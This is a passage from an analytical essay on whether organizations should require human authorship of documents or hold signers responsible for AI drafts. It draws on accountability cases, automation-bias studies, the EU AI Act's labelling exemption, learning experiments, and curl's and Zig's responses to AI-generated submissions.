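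Many readers care most about whether the writer understands the content. Some tenders include oral presentations because a buyer who asks a caterer how it will serve 900 meals wants to know whether it can. John Hewitt's group at Columbia University expects members to answer a first follow-up question for a similar reason. At a conference, an area chair who asks a reviewer to explain an objection to a proof will soon learn whether the reviewer read the proof.

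Questioning is less useful to NIH, which wants applicants' original ideas, because researchers can explain an idea well even if they didn't think of it. Questioning witnesses can even be misleading, because they may sincerely repeat an AI-improved statement like the one about the van.

Expecting to be questioned may matter as much as the questioning itself. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found that students use AI very differently when they know they will have to account for their work. It also warned that declarations "may be making things worse".

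The main drawback of questioning writers is the staff time it takes. Questioning the writers of 1,000 submissions for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. A second examiner would double that figure, and scheduling and reading the documents beforehand would add to it. For the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, the interviews alone would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

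An organization could question a random tenth of the writers instead, which would take 25 hours per 1,000 submissions. Everyone would have some reason to prepare, and being chosen would not imply suspicion. Or it could question only the people a detector flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, that meant 126 people, or about 32 hours. The 28 who had only polished their reviews would get a chance to show that they knew the papers. But some of the 98 who broke the rule could also pass, if they had read the papers before asking AI to write the reviews.

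The table shows how far each method helps to enforce the four kinds of rule.

| Method | No-AI rule | Polishing-only rule | Disclosure rule | Responsibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Makes a lie punishable but does not reveal it | The same, if the form defines polishing | Is what the rule requires, but omissions are hard to find | Adds little to a signature |
| Drafts and version history | Can reveal AI text but can't rule out AI use elsewhere | Best available evidence, because it can show whose ideas came first | Can confirm or contradict the disclosure | Can show whether the signer corrected the text |
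| Keystroke log | Shows that a person typed the text, not who composed it | Does not show where the ideas came from | Can contradict a claim to have typed the text | Little use |
| Questioning | Weak, since a person can study an AI text | Weak, since understanding an idea doesn't prove authorship | May lead the writer to admit undisclosed use | Best fit, because it tests whether the signer can explain and defend the text |

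## Whether human authorship keeps someone accountable

Questioning someone about a document is useful only if they can answer. Supporters of human-authorship rules expect that a person who composed a text can do so, while a person who only signed it may not be able to. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Holding someone accountable for a statement requires a person who can explain it.
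2. People can explain what they composed.
3. Organizations should therefore require people to compose the statements they answer for.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because writing a text may be only one way to become able to explain it. The argument also requires the premise that people generally can't explain what they didn't write.

### Explaining a text and composing it

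Bovens's definition of accountability includes a duty to explain, which supports the first premise. But courts also penalize people who did not know what they were signing. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the judge fined a lawyer for quotations he had never checked. The fine gives other lawyers a reason to check their quotations, and the court could look up the cases without the lawyer's help.

An explanation matters more when the reader has no other way to find out what happened. If a police officer testifies that software chose the word "into" in a report, the department can discipline the officer for signing an inaccurate account, but the jury still won't know how the suspect moved his hand.

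The premise that people can explain what they wrote is usually true, but officers forget, which is why they reread their own reports before a trial. John Hewitt's group at Columbia University has both a first-draft rule and a follow-up rule, and it would not need the second if writing guaranteed understanding. Hewitt also warns students about the technical-sounding terms that chatbots produce, which usually have no clear definition. A student could pick up such a term and repeat it in a draft written without AI.

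The argument's weakest assumption is that people can't explain what they didn't write. A lawyer who reads every case cited in an AI draft can defend the brief in court, perhaps better than a lawyer who wrote one from memory.

### Officials, executives and judges who sign others' drafts

People in authority have long put their names to other people's writing, and the law holds them responsible for it. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may even take decisions in a minister's name, because the minister answers for them to Parliament. Staff write most of each annual and quarterly report at a company listed in the United States, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed the report and know of no material falsehood in it. An executive who willfully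 certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Ministers and executives are held responsible for documents that their staff draft. Few people would trust a company's accounts more if the chief executive had typed them. If this arrangement works for ministers and executives, a rule that holds people responsible for what they send should be enough for AI drafts too.

American law requires senior officials to consider the decisions they sign, but makes it hard to check whether they did. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court allowed subordinates to sift and analyze evidence for the Secretary of Agriculture, but held that "the one who decides must hear." When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary should not have had to testify about how he had studied the evidence.

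In 2025, federal judges Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew AI-assisted opinions after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft Wingate's opinion, and an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Above the Law reported that they had previously described the mistakes as clerical, apparently to protect their staff.

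Senator Charles Grassley, who had demanded an explanation, accepted that staff misuse of AI helped explain the errors but said it "ultimately doesn't matter", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. He compared the judges to a lawyer who blames a paralegal for a bad brief. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft and has staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

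Grassley was right about who should answer for the opinions. Wingate's new procedure is also a good remedy because it makes checking easier without restricting who may write a draft. But it took a senator's letter to establish publicly that AI had been involved, and few people who sign documents will receive such a letter.

### What a human drafter adds

The best reply to this argument is that the clerk and the intern could also answer for what they had done, and the judges' letters named the tools. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes Neals's letter, which says that his chambers prohibited generative AI and that the intern's law school contacted him because the student had also broken its policy. The intern therefore had to answer to both the chambers and the school.

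If Neals had asked ChatGPT for the draft himself, he would have been the only person involved in producing it. If someone asks a chatbot why it cited a case, its answer may have little to do with how it generated the citation, and no law school can discipline the chatbot. A human drafter who can't find support for a sentence also has a personal reason to warn the judge before anyone signs the draft.

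The reply has limits, because two human drafters did not stop the errors in these cases. Extra people can also weaken accountability by giving everyone somebody else to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A signer who worked alone with a chatbot has no intern to blame. Removing the human drafter therefore makes it clearer whom to punish, but leaves fewer people who can explain what happened or who might have prevented it.

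### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system.

People seem inclined to blame the human when a team of a human and an AI makes a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. They rated how responsible one human member was, from 0 to 100, and gave ratings 7 to 14 points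 higher when the other member was an AI instead of a person. In one experiment, the ratings averaged 65.6 with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one.

The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which seems to explain why they held the person more responsible. The researchers did not preregister the experiments (publish their plan in advance), and an imagined mistake at a bank is very different from a real trial. But the results count against the common worry that people will avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

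Blame is fair only if the person could have done something else. In a preregistered experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each participant with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. It always kept the correct one, except in the last emergency, where every action led to a crash. Participants left with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six.

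People given one option also made the best decisions, since the AI had already removed the wrong options. They could have rejected the one that remained, but doing so would not have saved the drone, and across all groups people refused every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call such a refusal a "pseudo-choice".

An officer who may rewrite any line of an AI draft has a real choice, but it may become a pseudo-choice if the officer has ten drafts to sign before the end of a shift and refusing one means staying late to write the report from scratch. The officer might then feel less responsible for the report while everyone else holds them more responsible. Neither experiment involved documents, so nobody has shown that this happens, but a department could reduce the risk by giving officers enough time to correct or reject drafts.

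### How well people check what they approve

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. According to a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

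The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an AI that is wrong almost a third of the time would probably lose its users' trust in practice. Still, even the most experienced radiologists approved many errors they could normally have caught. Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those shown ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those shown error-free ones, although consulting ChatGPT was optional.

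*For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, is more encouraging. It reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers find omissions harder to spot than mistakes, because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that cites case documents to help people check debt claims that a court may grant because the debtor never responded. With it, reviewers worked faster and made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 62% fewer about the balance owed, where their accuracy rose from 86% to 95%. The citations probably helped because reviewers could check each answer against a document instead of deciding whether it sounded right.

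People don't always accept AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication (2025)* examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients and found that overall use was 19.4%. This low rate is weak evidence that they checked the drafts carefully, because the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

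An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarize an assessment and found the summary badly wrong. The client might have received the wrong care plan if she hadn't read the summary. She could catch the error because she had the assessment to compare it with. An officer correcting a police report can check it against their memory of the arrest, but a supervisor who sees only the finished report has no similar way to check it.

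*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behavior must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be possible to trace that behavior to someone who understood and could influence it. Writing the text normally meets both conditions. A signature alone doesn't prove that either is met, but signing an AI draft can meet both if the signer knows enough to find errors and has the power to correct them.

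A rule that makes signers responsible for what they approve may itself encourage better checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An organization can hold signers accountable in practice by comparing a random sample of approved drafts with their sources. If it investigates only complaints, signers will learn that careless approval usually has no consequences.

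### The exemption in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organization that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must label the text if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule does not cover private letters or internal company documents, and it exempts some police uses.

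The European Commission (2026) set a fairly high standard for review in guidelines published on 20 July. People with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar, having another AI review the text, or giving it "cursory editorial approval" is not enough.

Suppose a public agency has AI draft a flood warning. The agency can publish it without an AI label if an official who understands floods checks the river levels and the affected streets, then approves the warning. The agency must label it if the official only corrects the spelling, or if somebody has a chatbot rewrite the substance after the official approves it.

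Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Comms With AI's *Briefing, 30 November 2026* (2026), a newsletter for communications staff, gave the date as 2 December, but that is the deadline for watermarks from AI systems on the market before August. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* confirms that the recent amendments to the Act did not delay Article 50(4). An organization that had assumed the December date all along could have published unlabeled text for four months, at the risk of a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small company).

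The exemption is stricter than most responsibility rules because it requires a named person to review the text attentively as well as take responsibility for it. Attention is hard to prove. The newsletter advised teams to record who had signed off each text, but a name and a date don't show whether the review was careful. Notes on which facts the reviewer checked, and against which sources, would be better evidence.

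The responsible "person" may also be a company. The Commission wants contact details to be easy to find, so readers will know where to complain, but not necessarily who reviewed the text. This hardly matters for a flood warning, because readers need the warning to be correct and the agency can find out internally who approved it.

### Documents that need a particular author

A signer is enough if another well-informed person could have supplied the same content. Nobody else can supply a witness's memory, so the witness has to give the account before any software suggests one. A lawyer may still write it down after asking the witness what happened.

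A personal judgment also has to come from a particular person, though that person need not write every word. An area chair wants to know what a particular reviewer thinks of a proof, and a court wants a particular expert's opinion. If AI only turns the reviewer's notes into paragraphs, the judgment is still the reviewer's. A reviewer who starts from an AI's list of weaknesses and agrees with it may be able to defend every point, but the area chair has lost an independent opinion. A rule that lets AI help only with wording suits reviews and expert opinions, preferably with the original notes kept.

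Judicial opinions are a harder case because courts have long let clerks draft them while expecting the judge to make the decision. The judge should at least reach that decision before reading an AI's draft of the reasons, since the draft might influence the result.

For bids, accounts, legal citations, technical manuals and public warnings, verifying the content and naming a signer works as well as requiring a human to write it. A caterer's promise to serve 900 meals, for example, is no more reliable if the owner wrote it. The signer should have access to the sources and the authority to refuse to sign, and should be an individual wherever possible.

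In a police report, software could draft the list of seized property, provided someone checks it against the items. The officer should write the reasons for the search, because nobody else knows what they were.

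## Whether human authorship keeps writers and readers attentive

Organizations also adopt human-authorship rules to protect attention. They expect people to think harder about text they have to write themselves, and they hope that slower writing will leave readers with fewer, more worthwhile documents. Experiments only partly support the first expectation, because people who use AI but keep working at the task often learn as much as people who write alone. The effort of writing once helped readers identify serious writers, but a rule can restore that effort only if people obey it.

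### The MIT essay study

Alpert's policy for Clay states that "Writing is thinking" and warns that people who skip the writing will probably understand their subject less well. The best-known experiment on this question is the MIT Media Lab's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays on questions from an American college admission test. A third could use only ChatGPT, a third could use websites but no chatbots, and a third had no tools. Each person had 20 minutes to write each of three essays, in sessions spread over four months, while a headset recorded electrical activity in the brain.

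*Your Brain on ChatGPT* reports that after the first essay, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence they had just submitted, compared with 16 of the 18 people who wrote unaided. This result got most of the attention, but the later results are less alarming. By the second session, participants knew the question was coming, and 14 of the ChatGPT users quoted correctly. In the third session 12 did, while the unaided group stayed at 16 throughout. So the ChatGPT users could remember much of their text when they had a reason to, though still less than the unaided group.

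Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers swapped conditions. According to the results section, seven of the nine now writing unaided could quote their new essay, but only one of the nine now using ChatGPT could. If that is right, poor recall comes from using ChatGPT on a particular essay and is not lasting damage. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the discussion section reports the reverse.

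They also calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants, and doubt that reciting one sentence tests learning well. The MIT researchers had asked participants to summarize their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report how well the participants did.

The brain recordings showed the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, but this result is even harder to interpret. Kosmyna says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity can be a sign of deep engagement or of being overwhelmed, so it isn't necessarily good or bad.

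### What people learn when AI helps

Larger experiments that tested understanding instead of quotation have had more encouraging results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss asking them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem without AI. The AI group did no worse, and its less educated members did slightly better than similarly educated people who had worked without AI.

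Participants who relied heavily on the assistant wrote strong replies whether or not they put much effort into the task. But only those who also kept working at it themselves did substantially better on the follow-up. A boss who read only the email therefore could not tell which of them understood the problem.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write the essay. This comparison is only suggestive, because students chose how to use AI and only 9%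 of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write the essay.

The time limit may explain why AI helped. Both groups spent the same time on the task, so students who wrote less could read more. Outside a laboratory, people can spend the time they save on something else. An analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software, described in *PAUSE* (2026), fits this explanation. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily answer, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) also cites a randomized study by Barcaui in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower on a test 45 days later than students who had used traditional methods.

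The Signal, a newsletter, summarizes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers. On a final test without AI, those who had been given it outscored the others by enough to move a typical lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The lasting benefit went mainly to senior lawyers, while junior lawyers produced more good work and more poor work. A firm that wants to protect its juniors' training therefore has more reason to restrict AI for them than for its partners.

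When people use AI may matter as well. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment in which about 100 law students worked on a legal memo. Students who had used AI to pull the source materials together later wrote better analyses without it. When everyone then had to revise with AI, weak drafts often improved but some strong ones got worse. Rules that allow AI only for polishing permit it at this same revision stage, though these students' revisions may have gone well beyond polishing.

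### Catching mistakes in a draft

People can pay attention to a text they didn't write by checking it, but they often check AI drafts poorly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

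Writers can also feel more confident in text they have examined less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers made smaller edits to AI-generated abstracts than to human-written ones. When they didn't know who or what had written an abstract, they were more confident in their edits to the AI-generated ones. But the smaller edits could mean that the AI-generated abstracts needed less work.

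Whether editors catch an error in AI-written text depends partly on the kind of error. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines beginners who edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Most restored an obvious missing step in a recipe, but only two of 15 changed a description that put a circle in slightly the wrong place.

Doctors also leave things out when they write discharge notes without AI. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. The same doctors left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote those notes without AI. A human-authorship rule would have prevented the invented detail but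 not most of the omissions.

### Effort as a signal

Readers used to benefit from the effort of writing even when it taught the writer nothing. Suppose 100 people could apply for a job, and 20 of them are well suited to it and really want it. A tailored letter takes four hours to write, or $80 of the applicant's time at $20 an hour. The improvement in prospects is worth $200 to each of the 20 serious applicants, but only $40 to each of the others. Only the serious applicants will write one, so an employer who receives a tailored letter can infer that the sender is serious.

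If a chatbot can write the letter in a minute, each letter costs about 33 cents and all 100 applicants send one. Serious applicants now send 20% of the letters, the same as their share of all applicants, so the employer learns nothing from receiving one. Employers will soon stop giving weight to such letters, but at 33 cents each, the letters are still worth sending.

Economists call a cover letter that takes four hours to write a costly signal, an idea associated with Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. The signal works only if writing the letter isn't worth the effort for the applicants the employer wants to screen out. The letter's quality doesn't matter for this purpose, so a chatbot that wrote better letters would not help the employer.

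A no-AI rule would make the letters informative again if everyone obeyed it. But if the 20 serious applicants obey and the other 80 don't, the employer still gets 100 tailored letters and the honest applicants have each spent $80 for nothing, so an unenforced rule leaves them worse off than no rule.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals for signs that the worker had read the job description and understood the task.

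Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who sent tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and among the workers they hired, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish.

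Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average to apply after opening a job description. Even that little effort was an informative signal, because many workers didn't put it in.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. These results describe an extreme case and were not observed on the site, where proposals may still carry some useful information.

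The simulation also suggests that readers don't lose much. Employers would be about as well off as before, because they would hire less able workers but at lower wages, and the total value of the market would fall by only 1%. The main losers would be capable workers who could no longer stand out. The result may differ for readers who can't make up for a worse document by paying less, such as a judge or a volunteer who has to deal with every report.

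### curl and the flood of flaw reports

AI has made reports of security flaws harder to handle for the volunteers who maintain free software. Someone who knows little about the code can use AI to produce a detailed, convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and the maintainers have to read the code to find out that it is false. Ignoring a report is risky, because the flaw could be real and let attackers into other people's computers. From April 2019, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards called bounties to people who reported real flaws.

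Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried rules about authorship. According to LWN, a news site on free software, he added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Reporters answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting AI use. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

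In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that bug-bounty payments would stop on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, and that valid reports were still welcome.

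Ending the payments makes sense because they reward careless reports. If a bounty is $500 and a careless report has a 1% chance of being accepted, each report earns the sender $5 on average, a good return on two minutes with a chatbot. Without the bounty, a report earns nothing, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The drawback is that a researcher who spends three weeks looking for a serious flaw also gets nothing.

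### True reports that a rule would discard

When curl ended its bug bounty, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. AI has since become much better at finding flaws. By May 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had offered open-source projects access to the company's latest model through the Linux Foundation, so that maintainers could look for flaws themselves.

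The case for rejecting AI-written reports weakens as more of them turn out to be true. Suppose a project gets 100 of these reports, and each takes an hour to check. If five are true, a ban saves 95 hours of wasted work but leaves five flaws unfixed. If 50 are true, it saves only 50 hours and leaves 50 flaws unfixed. The ban also doesn't stop attackers from using similar models to find the same flaws.

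The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-written code and prose, as well as using AI for editing, translation or "brainstorming", even if a person writes the resulting comment. A separate rule reads "No LLMs for finding bugs." Someone who found a real flaw with AI, confirmed it by hand and described it in their own words would still break that rule. A rule that covered only authorship would allow the report, and would exclude only reports whose senders couldn't or wouldn't rewrite them.

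One reason for Zig's strict rule is that its developers review contributions partly to train people who may become long-term colleagues, and explaining a mistake does little to train someone who will paste the explanation into a chatbot. The rule also disadvantages second-language speakers less than other bans do, because they may post in their own language and let readers translate. This gives readers more work, but they can choose a translation program and know that a person wrote the original.

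The drawback is that Zig may have to turn away useful work. Willison (2026) notes that Bun, perhaps the most prominent program written in Zig, belongs to Anthropic and makes heavy use of AI. Bun's developers modified their own copy of Zig so that it compiles Bun four times faster. If AI wrote any of that code, Zig could not accept it under its own rule.

Flaw reports need an authorship rule less than testimony does, because their readers can test them. A project could require every report to include a short program that triggers the flaw. Running the program in an isolated environment might cut the time needed to check a report from an hour to five minutes, and the result wouldn't depend on who wrote the report. Some flaws are hard to demonstrate this way, and a sender could rig the test, but the requirement would catch most reports of flaws that don't exist.

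### AI writers and AI readers

Overloaded readers can also have AI do the first reading. Public buyers have begun to use it to summarize bids, many of which AI probably helped to write. AI often reads well. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they tended to miss different errors. A reader who suspects that one company's model wrote a text therefore has some reason to check it with another company's model.

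The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. *For the record* reports that human reviewers also struggle with omissions in medical notes. If an AI draft of a risk assessment leaves out a failed test, an AI reader may accept the draft as complete, and only someone who was present at the test would notice.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to a busy reader. A system that finds 71 real errors is useful if it also reports 30 false ones, but if it reports 700, reviewers will have the same problem curl had.

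People may also write more when reading takes less effort. An essay on legal work from AI as Normal Technology compares AI to the arrival of digital documents in litigation. Software could have made it cheaper to search the other side's files, but litigators used the growing number of documents to raise their opponents' costs, and total costs stayed high. If opposing sides draft and read with AI, they could likewise exchange ten times as many pages and reach the same settlement.

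This waste is easier to avoid inside a company because colleagues are not opponents. If an engineer uses AI to expand bullet points into a plan and a manager then uses AI to shorten it, each step can add or lose something. That is another reason to send the original points, as Clay's policy suggests.

Whether a document needs human attention depends on its purpose. If one AI reports a flaw in curl, another reproduces the crash, and a developer then fixes it, the lack of a human author does no harm. But if a manager requests a plan so that an engineer will weigh the alternatives, and AIs write and check the plan instead, no person has thought about it.

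### Limits on volume, length and reward

An organization can limit what reaches its readers instead of regulating authorship. Such limits, like NIH's cap on grant applications, are usually easier to enforce, and they let people with weak English use as much help as they want.

A cap on submissions per person works only if the organization can identify who is submitting. NIH knows its investigators by name and employer, but curl's reporters could get around a cap by opening new accounts. A cap also does little when the increase comes from more people submitting. On Freelancer.com, average applications per job rose from 29 to 63 in Galdin and Silbert's data, but the average per worker rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. Most of the increase came from more workers competing for fewer jobs. If a cap had held the average per worker at 10.4, each job would still have attracted about 51 applications.

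Limits on length work better against this kind of growth. The average proposal on the site grew from 89 words to 111, so an employer who read every proposal for one job would have gone from reading about 2,600 words to about 6,900. A limit of 40 words would bring the total back to about 2,500. But 40 words leave little room to show an understanding of the job, and the employer would still have 63 applicants to choose from.

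Organizations could also charge for submissions in a way that deters careless senders more than careful ones. Suppose a software project asked for a $50 deposit with each flaw report and returned it if the flaw was real. A researcher who is 90% sure would expect to lose $5, while someone sending guesses with a 2% chance of being right would expect to lose $49. The deposit is a costly signal, like the four-hour letter, but AI doesn't lower its cost. It would also exclude some capable people who couldn't afford it, and it would give the project a financial interest in rejecting reports.

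Zig uses a different limit for proposals to change the language. Anyone with a proposal must persuade a core team member to submit and champion it, so the team has to consider only the proposals its members choose to support. This works whether or not AI wrote the proposal, but it favors people who already know a team member.

None of these limits makes a writer think, since AI can fill a short form as easily as a long one. A manager who wants an engineer to consider a plan properly could ask for one page, written with any help the engineer likes, and say in advance that ten minutes of questions will follow. In the MIT study, ChatGPT users remembered far more of their essays once they knew that someone would ask about them.
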